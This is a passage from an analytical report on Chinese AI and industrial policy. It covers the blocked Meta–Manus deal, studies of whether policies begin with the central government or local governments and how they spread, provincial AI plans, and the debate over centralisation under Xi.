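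The data argument is weak for the period after mid-2025, because Manus had by then shut out Chinese users. The technology argument is stronger, but the agent ran on large language models, and the company's main asset was a small team that knew how to use them. That team had already left China, and under the terms reported in July the company would stay in Singapore. The order kept Manus out of American ownership but did not return it to China. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that Manus now plans to hire in China as well as abroad, which would reverse a small part of its move out of the country.

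Zhou Mi's argument about imitation is more convincing, because a $2 billion sale nine months after launch gave other founders a strong incentive to do the same. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, also saw the order as a signal that the central government would act to prevent losses of talent, technology and capital (NTU, 2026).

Critics worry about the same signal. Bloomberg's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) expected the order to have a chilling effect on the Chinese AI sector. If a company that originates in China remains subject to review permanently, ambitious founders have a reason to start their companies abroad, and venture investors, who need an exit, have a reason to prefer founders who do. *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora’s Box Manus Opened* (Ren, 2026) supports the decision but compares the shock to the halting of Ant Group's listing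 in 2020.

The evidence from 2026 does not yet show founders giving up on China. Registrations of generative AI companies kept rising in the first half of the year, but only two months of that period came after the order, and few of these companies were ever likely to receive a bid from Meta. DeepSeek and Moonshot raised billions of dollars after April, which shows that the best-known developers can do without foreign buyers. This is weaker evidence about companies the size of Manus in early 2025, which had to seek much of their funding abroad.

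Early departures are hard to count because a founder who leaves before registering a company never appears in Chinese statistics. The start-up is recorded as a local business in Singapore or California, and the founder may have good reason not to mention China. A better measure would be how many Chinese AI researchers and engineers start companies abroad each year, compared with the years before the order. Founders take time to decide, so figures for 2026 alone would show little.

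## Central and local control: evidence from policy documents

The central government pays more attention to famous companies such as Manus, DeepSeek and Unitree than to others, so their cases may not show who usually starts and spreads policy in China. To answer that question, economists have studied the documents in which governments announce policy. Officials issue orders, set targets and monitor one another largely through these documents. A local government's documents apply only within its own territory and cannot override those from a higher level. Computers can now sort millions of these texts, so researchers can compare policymaking by the central government, provinces and cities over two decades.

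### Where policies begin

Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies of every kind, from school fees to industrial parks, through 3.7 million documents. They took the policy names from the yearly work reports of prefectural governments from 2004 to 2020, using only the opening review of the previous year's work, which leaves out plans that nobody carried out. Research assistants and then GPT-4o removed vague phrases such as "promoting environmental protection" but kept specific policies such as the "river chief scheme". The economists then searched for each name in central, provincial and prefectural documents going back to 1980. They used the earliest document to identify where the policy began and later ones to track where it spread.

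Local governments were the first to introduce 82% of the policies, and the central government was first with the other 18%. Nearly a third of the local policies were never adopted elsewhere, and about a quarter later became national policies or central experiments. For example, Zhejiang province introduced a system for household waste in 2006, several other places copied it, and the central government adopted it in 2010.

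The 82% figure overstates local governments' independence, because central policies spread further. On average, a new central policy reached about 16 prefectures within three years, compared with fewer than four for a local one. About 63% of the policies that a typical prefecture carried out in a given year had never had central backing.

When the economists took policy names from the titles of all documents instead of from the work reports, the share of policies that began with the central government doubled to 36%, though local governments still began most of them. One possible reason for the increase is that mayors write work reports partly to impress their superiors and prefer to mention their own ideas.

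Luo and colleagues also asked whether some places are inventive or only some officials. They scored each prefecture every year on its policies of local origin:

*innovation score = average of (number of prefectures that ever adopted a policy ÷ this prefecture's place in the order of adoption)*

One measure of policy innovation gives a prefecture 100 points for starting a policy that 100 prefectures eventually adopt, and gives the tenth prefecture to adopt it 10 points. Because the Party moves officials between prefectures, economists could separate the effect of the leader from that of the place. The leader explained about 30% of the variation in scores and the place 6%. When a leader who had started a policy left office, its spread to other prefectures slowed by about 42%. Local leaders seem to promote the policies they started for as long as they can take credit for them.

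### Who writes industrial policy, and with which tools

In a paper that VoxChina summarised, the economists Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu collected three million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and used large language models to identify the industrial policies among them. They counted a document only if it came from a government, contained specific measures, favoured or restricted a particular industry or activity, and aimed at the long-term structure of the economy. Emergency help during the COVID-19 pandemic therefore did not qualify.

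Language models can invent answers, especially about long texts. To limit this, the VoxChina economists split the work into small steps, had the models quote the passage behind each answer, and checked that the quoted words appeared in the document. For the most important tasks, they combined the answers of several models. The models identified 768,387 documents, about a quarter of the collection, whereas a search of titles for 518 keywords would have found about 328,000. The additional documents included one supporting a local tourism programme called "Xiufeng Residents Tour", a name that no general list of keywords would include.

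The central government issued 13% of the industrial policy documents, provinces 45% and cities 39%. Counties and townships issued the other 3%, which probably understates their part because the economists who collected the documents concentrated on the three upper levels. The local share is large partly because there are 31 provincial-level governments and more than 300 prefectural ones. The central government and its ministries issued about 101,000 documents, compared with roughly 11,000 for the average province and 900 for the average city.

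Central, provincial and city governments also use different tools. The table gives the share of each level's industrial policy documents that include each tool. Provinces fall between the central government and the cities, and are closer to the cities.

| Tool | Central government | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Market access and regulation | 42% | 34% |
| Subsidies | 25% | 48% |
| Research and adoption of technology | 21% | 27% |
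| Labour policy, such as training | 16% | 27% |
| Infrastructure | 11% | 23% |
| Industrial clusters | 8% | 18% |

About 40% of the central government's industrial policy documents mainly regulate an industry, compared with 24% of the cities' documents. The robot industry followed the same pattern, with cities paying for much of the growth and a central regulator controlling access to the stock exchange. Cities also adopted newer tools such as industrial funds before the central government did. More than half of all the documents contain no subsidy, so researchers who measure industrial policy by subsidies alone miss a large part of it.

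### The turn towards the centre after 2013

Both studies date a change to about 2013, just after Xi Jinping became Party leader. Before then, a typical new central policy reached about ten prefectures within three years. Afterwards, it reached nearly three times as many, while local policies still spread to about five. The share of a prefecture's policies with central backing rose from around 30% to 42%, according to Luo and colleagues, and local versions became about twice as similar in wording to the central originals.

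The VoxChina economists found a similar change in the industries that cities support. After accounting for the province's choices, they found that central support for an industry was a poor predictor of a city's support before 2013 but was clearly linked to it afterwards. Richer cities and those whose leaders had personal connections in the provincial government followed higher levels of government less. Local governments also cited central documents more often after 2013, although this trend reversed slightly after 2018.

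Local officials followed central policies more closely in these years, although the central government's share of new policies did not grow much. Luo and colleagues think promotion is the reason. Among prefectural leaders who left office before 2013, those with an innovation score one standard deviation higher were 8.2% more likely to be promoted. This advantage disappeared after 2013. A compliance score, which measures early adoption of central policies in the same way, made no difference before 2013 but went with a 7.8% higher likelihood of promotion afterwards. These results control for local economic growth, which also helps officials' careers.

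The economists also checked whether corruption investigations were used to punish leaders, but those who followed central policies were no less likely to be investigated, and those who invented their own were no more likely. Xi's new Party bodies, the Central Leading Groups, are a second part of the explanation. In the six policy areas the economists examined where Xi set up a group, control had been shifting towards local governments until the group began work, then moved back towards the centre.

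This timing fits the incentive explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the Party may have promoted officials for their loyalty, which happened to show in their policies. Luo and colleagues also accept that changes in China's economy may have contributed. For example, a slower economy with more debt leaves mayors less money for experiments.

### Do industries chosen from above grow?

The VoxChina economists matched the documents to tax records and company registrations. Companies in industries that their city supported received about 6% more in subsidies on average and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term debt. More companies also entered these industries. Subsidies, cheap land and help with labour did most to attract them, while industrial funds had a mild effect. Public purchasing was associated with fewer new companies, probably because governments tend to buy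 from large or state-owned companies.

However, new companies had begun to appear a year before the supporting policy. Founders may have known what was coming, or officials may have backed industries that were already growing. Policy had a weaker and seemingly less reliable effect on productivity than on the number of companies. Productivity rose about a year after a supporting policy, but the gain then faded. Support for research helped most, while measures to encourage new companies were associated with lower productivity.

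Luo and colleagues examined whether policies suited the places that adopted them. One of their two measures uses business investment in the ten years before a policy:

*fit = industry's share of past investment in the city ÷ industry's share of past investment nationwide*

One measure of how well an industry fits a city is its share of investment in the city divided by its share nationwide. The other uses the strength of the industry's suppliers in the city. On both measures, the industries that cities promoted with central backing fitted 18–22% worse than those they promoted without it. The gap was the same among documents that offered subsidies, so it does not come only from mayors who repeat central slogans without acting on them. Wind power began in the windy north-west under local policies, but after 2013 central directives also pushed it into provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, which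 have little wind.

If these estimates are right, poor fit makes policies less effective. When fit was one standard deviation higher, a policy produced 29% more industrial output and 19% more patents on the investment measure, but only about 8% and 9% more on the supplier measure. Central direction also has a benefit. Mayors who compete for the same promotion avoid copying each other's good ideas, and this reluctance largely disappeared after 2013. Luo and colleagues estimated that the shift towards central control reduced output by 580 billion yuan a year through poorer fit and raised it by 121 billion by making mayors more willing to copy each other.

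These sums are very rough, and the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. A later summary in *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang 2026) puts lost output at 400 billion yuan and lost exports at 32 billion, whereas the earlier paper put lost exports at 437 billion.

The measure of fit has a further weakness for AI because it favours industries that a city already has. Few cities could have scored well on humanoid robots in 2023 because hardly anyone had invested in them. The central government also has aims other than local growth. Luo and colleagues found that it was more likely than local governments to promote products on a US list of critical supply chains. Central policies still fitted worse after the researchers accounted for these industries, but output, exports and patents do not measure security of supply. The Big Fund's spending on chips could be a poor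 way to promote regional growth and still be worth its cost if foreign suppliers stop selling.

### Why cities that copy others do worse

For each industry, the VoxChina economists ranked cities by when they first supported it. Cities that acted later attracted new companies at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of early cities, but their new companies had less capital. Companies in these cities also gained less revenue and profit from the policy, and some lost.

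One explanation is overcapacity. Cities that are late to support solar panels or electric cars enter markets that earlier cities have already filled. The other is that late cities choose badly. They were less likely than early cities to pick industries in which they had an advantage, more likely to offer simple help such as subsidies and cheap land, and did less to build clusters and support research. Their mix of tools was also more similar to that of the provincial and central governments, which suggests they had adapted it less to local conditions.

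Cities in the same province have become more alike in the industries they support. Where the overlap is greater, companies do a larger share of their trade within their own city, a possible sign that officials protect local firms from outside competition. The economists call all these results descriptive. They compare each city and industry with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between places. But an early city may have acted just when its industry was about to take off, which would make copying look worse than it is.

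### How provinces took up the 2017 AI plan

Neither of these studies examines AI separately. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, does. It collects 580 provincial documents on AI from 2017 to 2022 and compares the provinces' long-term plans with the national plan of 2017. By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provincial-level governments had issued a plan that cited the national one. Jiangxi responded within about two months. Beijing, the country's leading AI city, was the last to issue one, so a late plan does not imply a weak industry.

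The provinces followed the national plan in promoting AI but rarely repeated its reasons for doing so. The State Council's plan mentioned international competition or competitiveness 14 times, national security 8 times and defence 11 times, while all the provincial plans combined mentioned them 11, 4 and 14 times respectively. Most of the provincial references to defence came from provinces with large military industries, such as Shaanxi and Sichuan. Anhui wrote about competition, but with other provinces that already had AI plans. The provinces also wrote much more about applying AI than about basic theory, where the central government wanted breakthroughs.

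The central government wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan in 2020, but provincial targets added up to about 432 billion, even though only about half of the provinces set any. Beijing and Shanghai alone accounted for 212 billion, although Beijing's figure is an estimate based on its target for a later year. The provinces that set targets were evidently bidding for as much of the new industry as they thought they could get, or wanted their superiors to think they were, rather than dividing a national task among themselves.

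Khanal and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions behind a quick response. Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong shared strong AI companies and political weight in Beijing, but were weaker in academic research. This pattern covers only four provinces, and the paper's dates are inconsistent, since it names Jiangxi as the first to respond but lists a shorter delay for Guizhou.

Guangxi, a poor region on the border with Vietnam, fits none of the patterns. It issued 20 AI policies, more than Guangdong or Beijing, because its leaders wanted to make it a centre for AI trade with South-East Asia. We would expect cases like this from Luo and colleagues' result about individual leaders.

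A researcher who counts citations would class all 24 provinces as following the central government, though most of them mainly wanted local growth.

### What documents leave out

Counting policy documents does not measure the money or force behind them. A city notice about a robot competition counts as much as the launch of a fund worth hundreds of billions of yuan, and the order that undid Meta's purchase of Manus was one sentence long. The study of government venture capital by Beraja and colleagues is better evidence on who pays, because it follows shareholdings, but it does not show who gave the instructions.

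Informal instructions leave no public document. Neither large dataset would include the reported ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres or the securities regulator's advice to banks about robot listings. Local officials also make private arrangements, for instance over land, but the most consequential unpublished instructions reported in the AI industry came from central regulators. Document counts therefore probably understate central control of the industry.

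The earliest policy document does not always show where an idea originated. Shanghai's robot plan is dated one day before MIIT's humanoid guidelines, so a search for the earliest text might credit Shanghai even if the ministry had the idea first. Classification also adds some uncertainty. The share of industrial policies that promote strategic sectors is 56% in the VoxChina summary but 22% in the full paper.

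The two datasets end in 2020 and 2022, before the boom in chatbots and humanoid robots. Since then, the central government has set up national funds for AI and venture capital and tightened the rules for local funds. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. Because cities relied on subsidies more than the central government did, the division of tools in the table may already be out of date.

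### The dispute over who is in charge

DiPippo and colleagues describe a system that has become more centralised and more concerned with security under Xi, a description that fits chips best. In their account, the leadership used to want growth and to catch up with richer countries, but now puts self-reliance and technological leadership first. It keeps state-owned companies in the sectors that supply others and leaves faster-moving fields such as AI to private companies. The 15th Five-Year Plan aims for a "unified national market", with common rules that would limit the provinces' subsidy races.

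The RAND researchers point out that earlier attempts to reform local funds set ambitious goals and had uneven results. They also warn that centralisation may suppress the local experiments behind China's earlier success, a risk that Luo and colleagues try to measure.

Some security analysts go further and see a national effort led from the top. Williams (2025), who had recently worked at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a contest with the United States that will last decades, and a Party that sets its economic agenda at Xi's direction. Speeches and Party meetings are good evidence of what the leadership wants but weaker evidence of what mayors do. The provincial AI plans rarely mention international rivalry, which suggests that local officials have other priorities.

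Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar of Chinese technology policy, had reached a similar conclusion in 2018. As Khanal and colleagues report, Ding argued in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that provinces were pursuing their own economic interests and that outsiders should not mistake the result for one coordinated national effort. He was writing only a year after the national plan, so he could not have considered the later funds and chip rules.

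In American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, Farrell Gregory of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes a middle position, arguing that the central government sets the direction and then relies on provinces to compete. The main example is vouchers for computing power. After the NDRC encouraged them in December 2023, cities tried to outbid one another. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) also describes national programmes alongside local incentives.

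These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because DiPippo and colleagues mostly describe a change over time, while Ding described how things stood in 2018. A system can become much more centralised and still leave most of the work and choices to cities. The document studies support both points, since local governments began most policies but followed the central government much more closely after 2013.

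Gregory and Ding disagree more directly about whether local competition serves a central design. Gregory thinks central direction leads provinces to specialise, with western provinces supplying land and electricity and eastern cities developing models. The move of data centres to Inner Mongolia partly supports this view, though cheap electricity explains much of the move. The wider evidence is against it, because cities in the same province have increasingly chosen the same industries. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, describes provinces financing rival AI champions at each other's expense and credits market forces as much as the state for the rise of Chinese AI.

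The balance may also keep changing. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that AI policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. If so, a trend that ends in 2020 is a poor forecast for 2026. The central government's recent rules are more informative. In 2025 it told local governments not to set up funds to attract investment, and in 2026 it required provinces to file the industries that their funds may favour. It would have had little reason to do either if local competition were already working as Gregory describes.
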